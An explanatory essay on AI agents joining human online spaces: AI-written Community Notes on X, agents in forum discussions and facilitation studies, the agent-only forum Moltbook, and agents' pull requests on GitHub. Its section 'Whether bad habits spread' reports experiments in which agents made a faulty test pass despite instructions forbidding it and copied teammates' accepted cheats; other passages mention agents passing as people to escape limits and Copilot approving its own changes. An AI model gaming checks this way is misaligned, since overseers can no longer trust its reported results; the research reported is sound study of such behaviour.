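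People did better on the raw outcomes, with X showing 18.0% of their notes and 13.1% of the AI notes. But the AI writer had to wait until enough users had flagged a post. On the 814 posts that received both kinds of note, people had written 66% of their notes before the AI note arrived. Human notes received a median of 51 ratings and AI notes a median of 22, so the scoring penalty affected the AI notes more.

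To deal with this, Li and Bakker compared individual ratings, adjusting for differences between raters and between notes. On a scale from 0 to 1, raters in the political centre scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human notes, which averaged about 0.79. The result hardly changed when they also accounted for how long after publication each rating came.

They then rescored the notes using only people who had rated every note on a post, which left 13,721 ratings on 663 posts. AI notes scored 0.21 on average and human notes 0.18, a statistically significant difference. A slightly larger share of AI notes would also have appeared, 2.4% against 1.9%, but that gap could easily be chance. Both shares are so low because, with most of the ratings discarded, the penalty pulls nearly every score below the threshold.

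The advantage varied with raters' politics. When Li and Bakker sorted raters into three groups, it was 0.098 in the centre, almost the same on the left, and only about 0.012 on the right. Their summary, that AI notes receive more positive ratings across the political spectrum, is true of the group averages but overstates how even the result was. When their model treats outlook as a continuous scale, the advantage shrinks towards both extremes and becomes a disadvantage among raters well to the right. Because the scoring depends on agreement between the sides, popularity in the centre and on the left can't by itself make a note visible.

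The difference was small for the typical rater. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on one post, they gave both the same rating 71% of the time, preferred the AI note 15.8% of the time and the human note 13.2%.

Raters who explained their choices credited the AI notes with better sources and less biased language. Li and Bakker found that the AI writer cited Reuters in 7.7% of its notes, compared with 1.6% for people, who linked to other posts on X far more often. The most common complaint particular to AI notes was that the post didn't need a note. In a comparison on the same posts, raters who found fault gave this reason for 36.6% of AI notes and 25.7% of human ones. Often the AI writer had taken a joke or an opinion literally.

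R Street's much larger study shows a far greater advantage for AI notes, but the choice of posts probably accounts for a good part of it. The study covers 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026, of which 24 active AI accounts wrote 31,464. X showed 18.0% of the AI notes and 8.9% of the human ones. People can write about anything, including obscure cryptocurrency spam that few raters will look at, while AI writers work from lists of posts that users have already questioned. When Li and Bakker compared notes on the same posts, they found a much smaller difference.

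R Street also looked only at notes that had received a verdict, and found that raters approved 88.8% of AI notes and 68.5% of human ones. This excludes notes that nobody rated, but also those that X held back because their support came from one side. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about the disputes in which an agreed correction would be most valuable. R Street sorted notes by the words in them, so its satire category includes notes that correctly warn readers that a post is satire. X showed 25.9% of AI notes in that category and 6.6% of human ones, but this may not contradict the complaint about jokes.

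The most productive AI writers do better than the average volunteer but not better than the best volunteers. In June 2026, the AI writer that Miller and colleagues describe produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of the visible ones, so its notes were about one and a half times as likely to appear as everyone else's. But DiResta and two journalists at the publication Indicator report in their article *Briefing* (2026) that about 9% of that writer's notes are rated helpful when deleted notes are included, and that some of the most prolific human writers have a higher rate.

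All these figures measure whether raters accepted a note, not whether it was true. Miller and colleagues cite earlier research that judged 97% of a sample of notes about COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate, but that research dates from 2024, before AI writers arrived. An agent that learns from past votes may learn to write accurately, but it may also learn to avoid subjects on which accurate notes don't win votes.

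### Who runs the agents

Within a year, AI writers were producing a large share of the notes. Indicator reported that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026, and described the people behind such accounts as "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers". In October it emerged that X itself ran most of these accounts. The Community Writer, the program that Miller and colleagues describe, posts through several accounts, and X had by then published its code.

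| Period | Accounts counted | Share of visible notes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | Eight AI accounts | 5–10% a day | Columbia Journalism Review |
| December 2025 | All AI writers | 11% | Indicator |
| Early January 2026 | All AI writers | About 18% | Indicator |
| First three weeks of May 2026 | Eight AI accounts | 50.3% | Indicator |
| June 2026 | X's Community Writer | 52% | Miller and colleagues |
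| September 2026 | Six accounts running the Community Writer | 55% | DiResta |

DiResta argues that X has taken back much of the power that Community Notes was meant to give users. Miller and colleagues reply that the Community Writer uses the same public API as its competitors, has the same daily limits, and can't make a note visible without volunteers' votes.

Both descriptions are accurate, but the vote covers only the last step. The Community Writer drafted notes on posts about 240,000 times in June and submitted about 40,000. Its filters dropped the rest before any volunteer could see them. Volunteers then approved about 3,600. They can stop a bad note from X's software, but if it discards a good one, they would have to notice the gap and write the note themselves.

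X also has a financial advantage over its competitors. Li and Bakker's budget for AI models determined the size of their experiment. DiResta's bot can't read many state and local government websites, because they block automated visitors, and it would have to pay to search X for officials' replies. (DiResta approves every note before it goes out, so the bot isn't strictly an autonomous agent.) In *World's First AI Community Note*, nathanpmyoung thanks donors, without whom the team behind the first AI note to win approval would probably not have done the work. X runs its own models on its own data, including a version of Grok trained specially on Community Notes data.

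Being first also helps a note, because early notes collect more ratings. The delay that held back Li and Bakker's notes no longer affects X's writer much. By June, it had the earliest surviving note on 60% of the posts where another writer, human or AI, had also proposed one. Speed also helps readers. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites research finding that notes have historically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement was over.

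Writing more notes can't fix the shortage of raters. DiResta puts the share of notes still waiting for ratings at 88% and says it has barely changed in three years. Good agents can make better use of the available ratings. R Street found that AI writers used 304 ratings for each visible note, compared with 908 for people. The Community Writer deletes a note after as few as three ratings if it predicts the note will fail. This saves volunteers' time, but it also means that a few early raters can get a note deleted before people with other views have seen it.

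X has also tried a closer form of cooperation called "collaborative notes", in which an AI writes the draft and volunteers suggest changes. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) examined 19,146 of these notes and found that human feedback made them more helpful, especially when it challenged the draft's main claim. The system often adopted factual corrections but rarely adopted judgements about whether a post deserved a note, the same question Li and Bakker's writer found difficult.

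### Whether people withdraw

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025), which Li and Bakker wrote with several of X's engineers and other academics, proposed this mixed system and predicted that people would remain important for covering breaking news, niche subjects and whatever the programs overlooked. That requires volunteers to keep contributing even when a machine has often written a note first.

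Miller and colleagues call AI writing "additive". Visible notes per day rose by 86% between the start of September 2025, just before the first AI writer started, and 20 September 2026. In June, 42% of the posts with a visible note had no note proposed by a person. Miller and colleagues infer that volunteers saw the AI note and felt no need to write another, but the data would look the same if volunteers had given up.

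That increase and DiResta's figure together suggest that people now write fewer visible notes than they did before AI writers joined. For every 100 visible notes a day before AI writers, there were about 186 a year later. X's six accounts wrote 55% of these, which leaves about 84 for everyone else, including other AI writers. Visible human notes therefore seem to have fallen by around a sixth or more, though this is only an estimate because the two figures cover slightly different days in September.

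R Street, by contrast, found no decline in the number of notes people proposed, which stayed between about 54,000 and 70,000 a month until March 2026. People may have begun to leave after that, or they may be writing as much as before but with fewer of their notes reaching the public because AI notes get there first. The total could also have stayed steady because a few enthusiasts wrote more while many others stopped.

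Some of the decline may have started before AI writers existed. In March 2025 people began asking Grok to check posts in threads. It answers immediately, and nobody votes on its answers. Indicator reports that Renault, Mosleh and Rand counted 447,083 posts asking Grok for a fact-check between March and September 2025. They estimate almost 1.4 million requests when other wordings and Perplexity, another AI tool, are included.

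Grok can also confirm that a post is true, which Community Notes rarely does. *Fact-check?* (2026) found that only 27.3% of the notes on posts people had asked about judged the post not misleading, compared with 19.6% of all notes. Someone who only wants reassurance before sharing a story has little reason to request a note.

In another working paper described by Indicator, Zhou and Hou used data from the three months before Grok's arrival to project how Community Notes would have developed without it. In the three months after Grok arrived, requests for notes, active contributors, notes written and ratings all fell significantly below that projection.

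The timing fits the idea that people asked Grok instead, but it doesn't prove it. Grok became available across X, so there was no comparable group of users without it, and three months is a short period for projecting a trend. A quieter news season, a change to the site or volunteers' waning interest could have caused some of the fall. Renault and colleagues also saw a large drop in proposed notes and suspect that Grok acts as a substitute, but they say their paper gives no evidence of a causal effect. A fall in requests now also doesn't mean that people have stopped raising doubts, because X treats a question to Grok as a reason to send the post to AI writers.

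X could test the effect of AI writers more directly by leaving a random tenth of posts off the lists it sends them for a few weeks. If people wrote more notes on those posts than on the others, that would be good evidence that AI notes discourage them. Li and Bakker considered it infeasible to assign posts at random to people or programs because volunteers choose what to write about, but this test would restrict only the AI writers. It would not measure the effect on volunteers who had already left.

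## What agents add when they join a human discussion

Agents that write for Community Notes don't have to converse, because nobody expects the writer of a note to reply. A site that limits all its agents to jobs like this loses whatever they could add as conversation partners, most obviously replies. Many people who post on a forum get no response. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (Chakraborty, You and Banerjee, 2026) cites earlier research in which people gave a lack of response as one of their main reasons for staying silent.

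### Nine threads about Thanksgiving

To find out whether agents could help, Chakraborty and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment over four days in November 2026. For extra credit, 221 undergraduates in a marketing course at an American university discussed Thanksgiving memories and traditions on a Reddit-like site. The site placed each student in whichever of nine threads had the fewest participants. Three threads had only people, three also had "generic" agents, and three also had "persona" agents, which each imitated a type of Reddit user with a particular age, gender and writing style. In the threads with agents, after every two comments by people, the program picked one of the thread's four agents at random and gave it a chance to comment.

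All students, including those in the human-only threads, had read on the consent form that AI agents might take part. The agents had no label, and their display names looked like the made-up names the site gave the students. Each student had to post at least once, could leave after six minutes, and could come back on later days.

| | People only | Generic agents | Persona agents |
|---|---|---|---|
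| Students | 73 | 74 | 74 |
| Posted but received no reply | 63% | 27% | 21% |
| Replies to other students, per student | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Replies to agents, per student | – | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Posted a second time | 56% | 55% | 58% |
| Similarity among students' comments | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| How far students felt heard, out of 7 | 4.5 | 5.1 | 4.5 |
| Willingness to join another discussion, out of 7 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 3.6 |
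| Suspected that an AI was present | 61% | 66% | 64% |

The drop in unanswered students was largely a result of the study's design. Agents got regular turns and replied to about 70% of the students in their threads, and the researchers counted those replies like any others. Students replied to each other less often with generic agents and no more often with persona agents. Including replies to agents, students wrote more replies in total, 0.67 each with generic agents and 0.77 with persona agents. They still wrote only about two comments each, so the agents seem to have led them to write some replies in place of stand-alone comments.

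Students who got a reply within five minutes usually posted again, while most of those who got one later had already left. Replies came that fast only because of the agents, since no student in the human-only threads got one within five minutes. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that timely replies keep people in a discussion. But the share of students who posted a second time was almost the same in all three conditions, so the agents did not noticeably increase it. The students still on the page to see a quick reply may have been those who would have posted again anyway.

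Generic agents asked a question in 68% of their comments. When one student described the family dog eating the Thanksgiving dinner, an agent asked whether anything was left, and the student returned to continue the story. Persona agents asked fewer questions and talked about themselves, using "I" or "my" in 94% of their comments. Only the generic agents made students feel more heard. A forum that wants this benefit therefore has little reason to let an agent invent childhood memories, and readers who found out could reasonably resent it.

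Most students in the human-only threads also suspected that someone there was an AI. A general notice that agents may be present, without a label on each one, apparently makes people doubt everyone. Because of this suspicion, the experiment did not compare agents with an ordinary forum, where people may assume they are talking to other people.

### Measuring how alike comments are

The more surprising result is that students' own comments became more varied when agents were present. To measure this, Chakraborty and colleagues used a language model that converts each comment into a long list of numbers, called a vector. Comments with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The similarity of a thread is the average cosine over all pairs of comments:

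similarity = (sum of the cosines of all pairs) ÷ (number of pairs)

Suppose each vector had only two numbers, and two comments about football were (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), while a comment about a film was (0, 1). The cosines of the three pairs would be 0.8, 0 and 0.6, which average about 0.47. Without the film comment, the average would be 0.8. Chakraborty and colleagues used the first 15 human comments in each thread, which make 105 pairs.

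A lower score means a wider spread of subjects, which is not always an improvement. Fifteen comments on unrelated subjects would get a very low score. The change seems harmless here, since people in the human-only threads kept returning to football and "Friendsgiving" (a Thanksgiving meal with friends), while the other threads also covered games, films and other holidays.

The result is fragile, however. Each figure is an average of only three threads, and the paper gives no confidence interval or significance test. Because people respond to what they have just read, a thread that leaves the usual subjects early can stay off them. Two threads at 0.40 and one at 0.10 would average 0.30, the same as the generic-agent condition. The preregistration limits researchers' freedom to choose a flattering analysis, but it doesn't make up for the small number of threads. This experiment gives only a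 first indication of the effect, though a larger one might well confirm it.

The score also leaves out the agents' own comments, which made up about a third of what a reader of those threads would see. Simulations in the same paper suggest what these comments do to a discussion. Chakraborty and colleagues had GPT-5.2 add 15 comments to each of 120 Reddit threads about technology, games, entertainment and relationships, starting from the post alone or from up to 25 of the human comments. The agents were far more polite than people. On a scale where higher scores mean ruder or more hostile language, people averaged 0.108, generic agents 0.028 and persona agents 0.035.

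The agents' comments were also much more repetitive than people's. Similarity was 0.541 among generic agents' comments, 0.458 among persona agents' comments, and 0.225 among people's comments on the same posts. These differences are statistically significant and come from many more threads than the experiment. The researchers created 68 personas by combining 17 writing styles found in real Reddit comments with two age groups and two genders, but the personas' comments were still about twice as similar to each other as people's were.

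Choosing more personas from groups that seldom post did not widen the range (0.459), though it changed some of the subjects. With more female personas, the technology threads included more discussion of job loss, caregiving and how easy products are to use. If a site used such agents to represent people who stay away, the comments would reflect a model's approximation of what those people care about, and the site would have less reason to find out why they stay away.

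The simulations and the experiment are compatible, because an agent can write predictable comments and still ask a question that gets an unpredictable answer. But this depends on people doing most of the talking, as they did in the experiment.

### Agents that help a group from outside

An agent can be useful in a discussion without being an ordinary member. In several experiments, an AI acted as a facilitator, whose job is to help a group talk without taking a position.

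Alsobay and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, put 1,475 people into 281 live groups that had to choose a city for an imaginary sporting event. Each member knew some facts the others didn't, so the group had to pool them to find the best choice. Some groups had a facilitator run by GPT-4o, some had a human facilitator, some got a single message encouraging them to share information, and some had no help. The AI facilitator increased information sharing by getting the least engaged members to contribute more. But neither the AI nor the human facilitators significantly affected the final choice.

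*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), a similar experiment with 414 people, compared an AI that assisted the whole group with one that assisted members individually. The group-level AI was the best at bringing out what made the strongest candidate stand out. In half of its groups, two or three members ended up with access to information about all of that candidate's exceptional qualities. Sharing facts is only part of the task, though, as the groups choosing a city showed.

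People may also like a facilitator more than its results justify. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), 879 people worked in groups to divide money among charities. They preferred having an AI facilitator and said they felt more included, but they did not participate more or reach significantly more agreement. In some cases the facilitators also shifted money towards particular causes. An AI without a vote or an opinion can therefore influence a decision, perhaps through which points it repeats or whom it asks to speak next. Satisfied participants may not notice this influence, so a site that uses a facilitator should check the group's decisions as well as the participants' ratings.

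*LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) offers the clearest comparison between member and facilitator. In two preregistered trials, groups spent ten minutes discussing whether AI should be used in healthcare, and a bot introduced arguments that nobody had raised. Some groups saw it as "Alex" and others as "Alex (Moderator)", and the second trial added "Alex (AI Moderator)" and "Alex (AI Participant)". The bot widened the range of arguments even when its name disclosed that it was an AI, so an agent can provide this benefit without passing as a person. It also doesn't need the rights of a full member, because the bot's only task was to introduce missing arguments.

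A rule that agents may speak only when summoned would prevent some of these benefits. Someone whose post has gone unanswered may not think to call an agent, and a group can't ask for an argument that none of its members has thought of. It would be better to let a labelled agent speak without being summoned, but only for one stated purpose, such as asking a question under a post that nobody has answered. An agent that replies within minutes may catch the author before they leave, but it also gives other people less chance to reply first. Students in the generic-agent threads replied to each other less, so it may be better for the agent to wait an hour, even if some authors leave in the meantime.

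### A forum for agents alone

Agents could instead have a forum of their own, which people may read but not write on. Moltbook, which opened on 28 January 2026 with a design copied from Reddit, is the largest test of this idea. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (Goyal, Pal and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent joins. The owner directs the agent to a public file of instructions, which it follows to register. The owner then usually claims the agent by posting on social media. From then on, the agent checks the site on a schedule and can post, comment, vote and follow other agents without anyone approving each action. The owner steers it mainly through a written description of its character and interests. Meta bought the site in March and brought the founders into its AI research division, according to Reuters' *Meta acquires AI agent social network Moltbook* (2026).

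In aggregate, activity on Moltbook looks much like activity on a human forum. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analysed more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments and found that, as on human sites, a few posts got most of the attention and interest in each post faded over time. The conversations differed from those on human forums. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 122,438 early posts and found that agents wrote about their own identity and consciousness, software tools, markets, security and helping people, mostly in a neutral tone. They rarely had sustained exchanges with each other.

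Goyal and colleagues compared five Moltbook communities with Reddit communities on the same subjects. The most active 1% of agents wrote 47.7% of the content, compared with 13.5% for the most active 1% of Reddit users. The agents used less emotional language and made more assertions, and the gap was widest in the community for people who want to get something off their chest. Moltbook's threads, with a similarity of 0.321, were more varied than Chakraborty and colleagues' single-model simulations but less varied than people's threads. Having many models and many owners seems to increase variety, though the Moltbook threads also covered different posts.

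Agents on Moltbook also seldom disagree. Hua, Lin and Hsieh (2026), in *Do AI Agents Gossip?*, studied threads that began with a judgement of someone who was not taking part. Among threads with usable replies, somebody challenged the judgement in 21.3% on Moltbook, compared with 65.1% on PTT, a large Taiwanese forum for people. The forums differ in language, period and subject, and AI programs classified the replies. After Hua and colleagues corrected for classification errors that human annotators had found, the rate on PTT was still 1.5 to 3.6 times the rate on Moltbook. A discussion meant to catch mistakes, such as a code review, would gain little from participants who seldom disagree.

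### How much of Moltbook people wrote

Moltbook's most famous posts, about machine consciousness, a crustacean religion and the end of humanity, may be poor evidence about agents. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) used the regularity of posts to try to separate agents acting on schedule from agents that a person was prompting. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by the average gap. An agent that waits 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours between posts scores about 0.18. An account with gaps of 0.1, 0.2, 11.7 and 4 hours has the same average gap but scores about 1.18.

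Li treats accounts that score below 0.5 as autonomous and a score above 1 as a sign of human influence. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5 and 54.8% scored above 1. None of the six viral themes Li traced began with a clearly autonomous account.

Those percentages are rough, because an unreliable computer can make an agent's posts irregular, and an agent can post on schedule about what its owner told it to promote. Li's main check on the method is a 44-hour shutdown, after which every agent needed new credentials. Accounts with irregular timing made up 87.7% of those posting in the first six hours, and Li infers that people came back first. But Li also says that regular accounts surged over the next few days because they needed no manual set-up, which contradicts the first explanation.

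Moltbook's ownership records are better evidence of human control. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people owned the site's 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. *When Agents Talk* (2026) adds that even agents running unattended follow files in which their owners set the agents' beliefs, subjects and posting rules. People also got around the site's checks to run spam campaigns. Moltbook later introduced a puzzle meant to keep people out, but a person can give it to a chatbot to solve.

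A separate forum for agents, such as Moltbook, spares people unwanted replies and gives researchers something to study. It can't replace taking part in human discussions, because agents there don't answer people whose questions went unanswered elsewhere. It also doesn't keep people out, so readers can't be sure whether a post comes from an agent or a person.

### Whether bad habits spread

Agents that read each other's work may copy its faults. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests was faulty, so no correct solution could pass them all. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test and told agents to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

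When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams that shared a record of members' work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated too.

Warnings worked better when they came early. When one teammate had cheated and the record did not say whether the work was accepted, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest agent cut that to 12, and two cut it to 2. In another experiment, when the record had already marked the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. The choice of model also mattered a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

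Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The cheating did not carry over to the next problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a different experiment, though, agents that had seen a cheat accepted were more likely to cheat again later in the same conversation.

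On a forum, votes could have the same effect as the "accepted" mark. If a post breaks the rules but gets hundreds of upvotes, agents that read it see both an example and a sign of approval. If a moderator marks the post as against the rules but leaves it visible, agents may still copy it. Deleting it might work better, though Vaid did not test that.

This evidence comes from programming, so applying it to conversation is still an inference. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and cheating was the only way to pass the faulty test. An agent in a discussion seldom has to break a rule to solve a problem, so bad habits might spread more slowly there. But they could also spread faster, because discussions usually have no clear test of whether a comment is good.

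### When anyone can bring a hundred agents

Chakraborty and colleagues ran every agent in their experiment and had nothing to sell. On an open platform, strangers would run the agents, and some would want to advertise a product or win an argument. The students had also agreed to take part in a study, unlike most forum readers. Thanksgiving is also an uncontroversial subject, and the researchers warn that their results may not hold for contentious ones.

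The number of agents matters even more. Each thread in the experiment had about 25 students, who wrote about 50 comments in total, and the agents added about 25. If five of those students had each brought 100 agents, and each agent had commented once, everyone would have received a reply, but only one comment in eleven would have come from a person. Measured by the share of unanswered posts, this thread would have been more successful than any in the experiment.

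On 5 February 2026, four accounts on Moltbook posted about 118,000 comments, and over Li's first observation period they wrote 32% of all comments on the site. They usually commented within about 12 minutes of a new post, compared with 2.4 hours for other accounts, and nearly always chose posts with few upvotes. Li attributes these comments to a coordinated flood, probably controlled by one person. The agents in the experiment looked useful because they also replied quickly to overlooked posts.

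An owner can get around a limit on each account by registering more accounts. Moltbook asked people to claim their agents but let one person claim hundreds. A limit on each owner would help, as would the experiment's rule of one agent turn after every two comments by people. Under that rule, adding more agents to a thread would not increase the total number of comments, because the agents would compete for the same turns. Both limits apply only to agents that the site can recognise, so an operator can escape them by passing an agent off as a person.

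## Code hosts, reviewers' time and rules of admission

Agents already write much of what people have to read on GitHub, the largest site for hosting code. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that 110 million pull requests in September began with an agent's draft, over 40% of the total, up from 17% in March. The count presumably includes drafts that a person checked or rewrote before sending, so autonomous agents account for only part of it.

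A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code. In one respect it is like the output of a tool, because it lists lines to add and delete, which a computer can test without knowing who wrote them. But opening one also starts a conversation. A maintainer may ask why the project needs the change, whether it will break something else, or who will look after it in two years. The maintainer expects the author to answer, and other people can join in.

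Code hosts are the hardest place to separate tools from participants, because a change is much harder to review when nobody will discuss it. X can let an agent post on its own timeline while blocking its replies to strangers. But if a code host lets an agent submit code, either the agent or a person acting on its behalf has to take part in the discussion.

### GitHub's accounts and its own agent

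Software can act on GitHub through a person's account, a machine user account or an app. GitHub describes user accounts as "intended for humans" but also lets people create them to automate work, and calls these machine users. Other people may be able to tell that software runs such an account only from its name and profile. An app is closer to the tool channels on X and Discord. According to GitHub's developer page *About apps*, an app acts under its own identity, with "narrow, specific permissions", in the repositories (projects' stores of code) that its installer selects. GitHub marks app accounts as bots in its data. An operator can avoid that mark by giving an agent the login of an ordinary account, and everything the agent does will then appear under that account's name.

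GitHub's own agent, Copilot cloud agent, has a much narrower role than most human contributors. It starts work when someone assigns it an issue (a bug report or request) or mentions it in a comment on a pull request. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*, a training page from GitHub's owner, says that only people who can already change the project's code may do this, and that the agent ignores comments from anyone else. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* adds that it works in one repository at a time, for at most 59 minutes, and opens exactly one pull request per task.

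The pull request starts as a draft under Copilot's name, and GitHub credits the changes jointly to Copilot and the person who requested them, so readers can see that software wrote the code and who asked for it. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* explains that if a project requires approvals, the requester's own approval doesn't count and somebody else must approve the change. Without this rule, one person could have the agent write code and then approve it as though it were a colleague's work. If a maintainer works alone and hasn't required approvals, nobody else checks the change.

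Projects also run automated jobs on new code, and some of these jobs have access to passwords or other secrets. By default, the jobs don't run on Copilot's changes until a person clicks a button to allow them. Administrators can remove this check, but GitHub warns that unreviewed code might then gain write access to the repository or reach its secrets.

Administrators can also let Copilot start on a schedule, or whenever somebody opens an issue, without a person summoning it each time. In August 2026, GitHub enabled Copilot's separate reviewing tool to review bots' pull requests automatically, including Copilot's own. A few days later, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that administrators could count the tool's approval towards the required number of approvals. Together, these options seem to let Copilot write a change and then approve it. Microsoft's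 *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks* says that Copilot's pull requests need human approval, but this may not hold for projects that turn on the new approval option. The option is off by default, and administrators can limit it to chosen files, which is sensible if they include documentation and exclude code that handles passwords.

InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) describes a similar compromise in GitHub's system for running coding agents as automated jobs. The agent has read-only access by default, and separate jobs with their own permissions handle writes. These protections don't cover a project that gives its agent direct write access or adds custom jobs.

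All these limits apply to agents that a project has invited. An agent run by a stranger needs no invitation, because public projects on GitHub accept pull requests from anyone by default. The stranger may never have looked at the pull request the agent submits.

### What a review costs

Agents have reduced the effort of writing code more than the effort of checking it. Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable*, call this the "generation-verification asymmetry". Mitchell (2026), in *GitHub adds moderation tools for open source maintainers*, quotes a comment collected by GitHub in which a maintainer asks how much time to spend on "something that you didn't spend any time on".

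Suppose that a review takes 30 minutes, that a good change saves the project 120 minutes of work, and that a bad one saves nothing. If a share p of the changes is good, the average gain from reviewing one is:

gain in minutes = 120p − 30

The gain is positive only if more than one change in four is good. A maintainer with 20 pull requests waiting would spend ten hours on them and need at least six good ones to gain anything. The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions, as the variations below show. Each changes one thing in the original example, and all the figures are invented.

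| Assumption | Share of changes that must be good |
|---|---|
| Original example | 25% |
| Reviews take 60 minutes because the changes are larger | 50% |
| One bad change in ten gets through and costs 240 minutes to repair | 37.5% |
| The maintainer can recognise a bad change in 5 minutes | About 5% |
| Advice to a new contributor brings 20 minutes' worth of later help, on average | About 8% |

Quick rejection makes the largest difference. If rejecting a bad change takes only five minutes, a maintainer has time to look through submissions even when very few are good. But a quick look will also discard some good changes, and contributors may not learn why.

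The last row helps explain why maintainers used to be patient with weak work. Robles and German (2026) point out in *You can contribute if you* that preparing a contribution once took enough effort that many people gave up before submitting anything. Maintainers could treat a submission as a sign of commitment, and helping its author might benefit the project later even if the code was poor. Submitting code that an agent wrote shows much less commitment, and the maintainer's advice may go to a program whose operator never reads it.

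The calculation also treats the project as a single person. In practice, a fix mostly benefits users, while one or two volunteers do the reviewing. The volunteers may reasonably stop well before reviewing stops being worthwhile overall.

### How often maintainers accept agents' changes

Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026) report the newest large set of acceptance rates in *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*. They studied 349,156 pull requests, opened between January 2025 and May 2026, that changed the files projects use to set up servers and networks. They called an agent "disclosed" if the pull request came from an agent's account or had an agent's signature in its description. They called it "silent" if the pull request came from another account but some of the saved changes carried a trace such as "Generated with Claude Code". Neither category shows whether a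 person checked the work before submitting it, and pull requests from agents that left no trace were counted as people's.

Projects merged (accepted into their code) 87.4% of silent agents' pull requests and 78.9% of people's. Within the same project, however, they merged silent agents' work 4.0 percentage points less often than people's. This can happen if agents send more of their pull requests to projects that accept nearly everything. Suppose one project merges 95% of people's changes and 91% of agents', while a stricter one merges 50% and 46%. If agents send 90% of their changes to the lenient project and people send only 60% of theirs there, the overall rates are 86.5% for agents and 77% for people, even though agents do worse in both projects.

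Disclosed agents did worse still. For the same type of change in the same project, their pull requests were 8.4 percentage points less likely to be accepted than people's. Maintainers may mark down work they know is an agent's, or people may supervise disclosed agents less closely. The study did find one sign of equal quality. In 2,645 matched pairs of changes, agents introduced configuration choices that tend to waste resources at a rate of 10.4%, compared with 10.3% for people.

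Acceptance rates elsewhere are lower. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) divides each project's development into four stages and reports a peak acceptance rate of 68.2%, in the third, with Claude doing best of the five agents compared. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines where agents' changes fail by comparing agents' and people's pull requests reviewed by the same maintainers. Agents were less likely than people to get another person's approval, but approved changes were merged at the same rate for both.

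Although all these rates are far above one in four, they don't show that maintainers should welcome agents' pull requests, because they can't simply replace p in the formula. The rates include changes that people made with agents in their own projects, where acceptance is close to a formality. A merge also doesn't prove that anyone judged the change to be good. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests have no record of a human review.

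Even a recorded review may not come from a person. *Merged, Not Measured* found that in crewAI, a project for building teams of agents, 220 of 283 pull requests by agents had a comment from a maintainer's account beginning "This review was made by a crew of AI Agents". On 162 of those 220, nobody else had commented except the pull request's author. One such review arrived two minutes after an agent called Devin opened a pull request. No approval followed, and Devin closed the request eight days later because there had been no activity.

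Maintainers dismiss low-quality AI output as "slop". Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular projects and found 1,786 pull requests marked as slop or something similar in their title or label. The monthly number grew from 62 in January 2026 to 342 in May, then levelled off. Maintainers rarely merged these changes and typically closed them within three days, usually without giving a reason. Contributors had disclosed their use of AI in only 14% of cases.

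This near-total rejection reflects the sample Raskin and colleagues chose, which included only changes that maintainers had already flagged as bad. The changes came from only 76 projects, and two of those received over 40% of them. Many other maintainers probably close such work without labeling it. For a well-known project that gets changes from strangers' agents, the share worth accepting must lie between these results and the rates above, a range that includes the one-in-four threshold.

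Software can do some of the checking before a maintainer looks. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises earlier research that found the main reasons for rejecting agents' pull requests included duplication, failed tests and abandonment by reviewers. Software can catch many of the duplicates and all of the failed tests, which would bring the project closer to the five-minute rejection in the table.

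### What projects' rules allow

Popular projects with written AI rules mostly permit AI, usually with conditions. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) examined the 2,000 most popular suitable projects on GitHub and 36 other well-known projects and organisations. It found 281 AI policies, of which 83.3% permit or encourage AI in code and 14.9% forbid it. Of all the policies, 67.3% require a high level of human involvement (such as understanding and testing the change), 48.8% require disclosure, and 43.4% make the human contributor accountable. The researchers found no AI policy for most of the 2,000 projects.

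Hora and colleagues also counted 188 countermeasures against slop in these policies. The most common were closing pull requests with little or no review (48.4%) and banning users (20.8%). Bans on autonomous agents accounted for 26 of the countermeasures (13.8%). If no policy contains two such bans, about 9% of the 281 policies bar autonomous agents.

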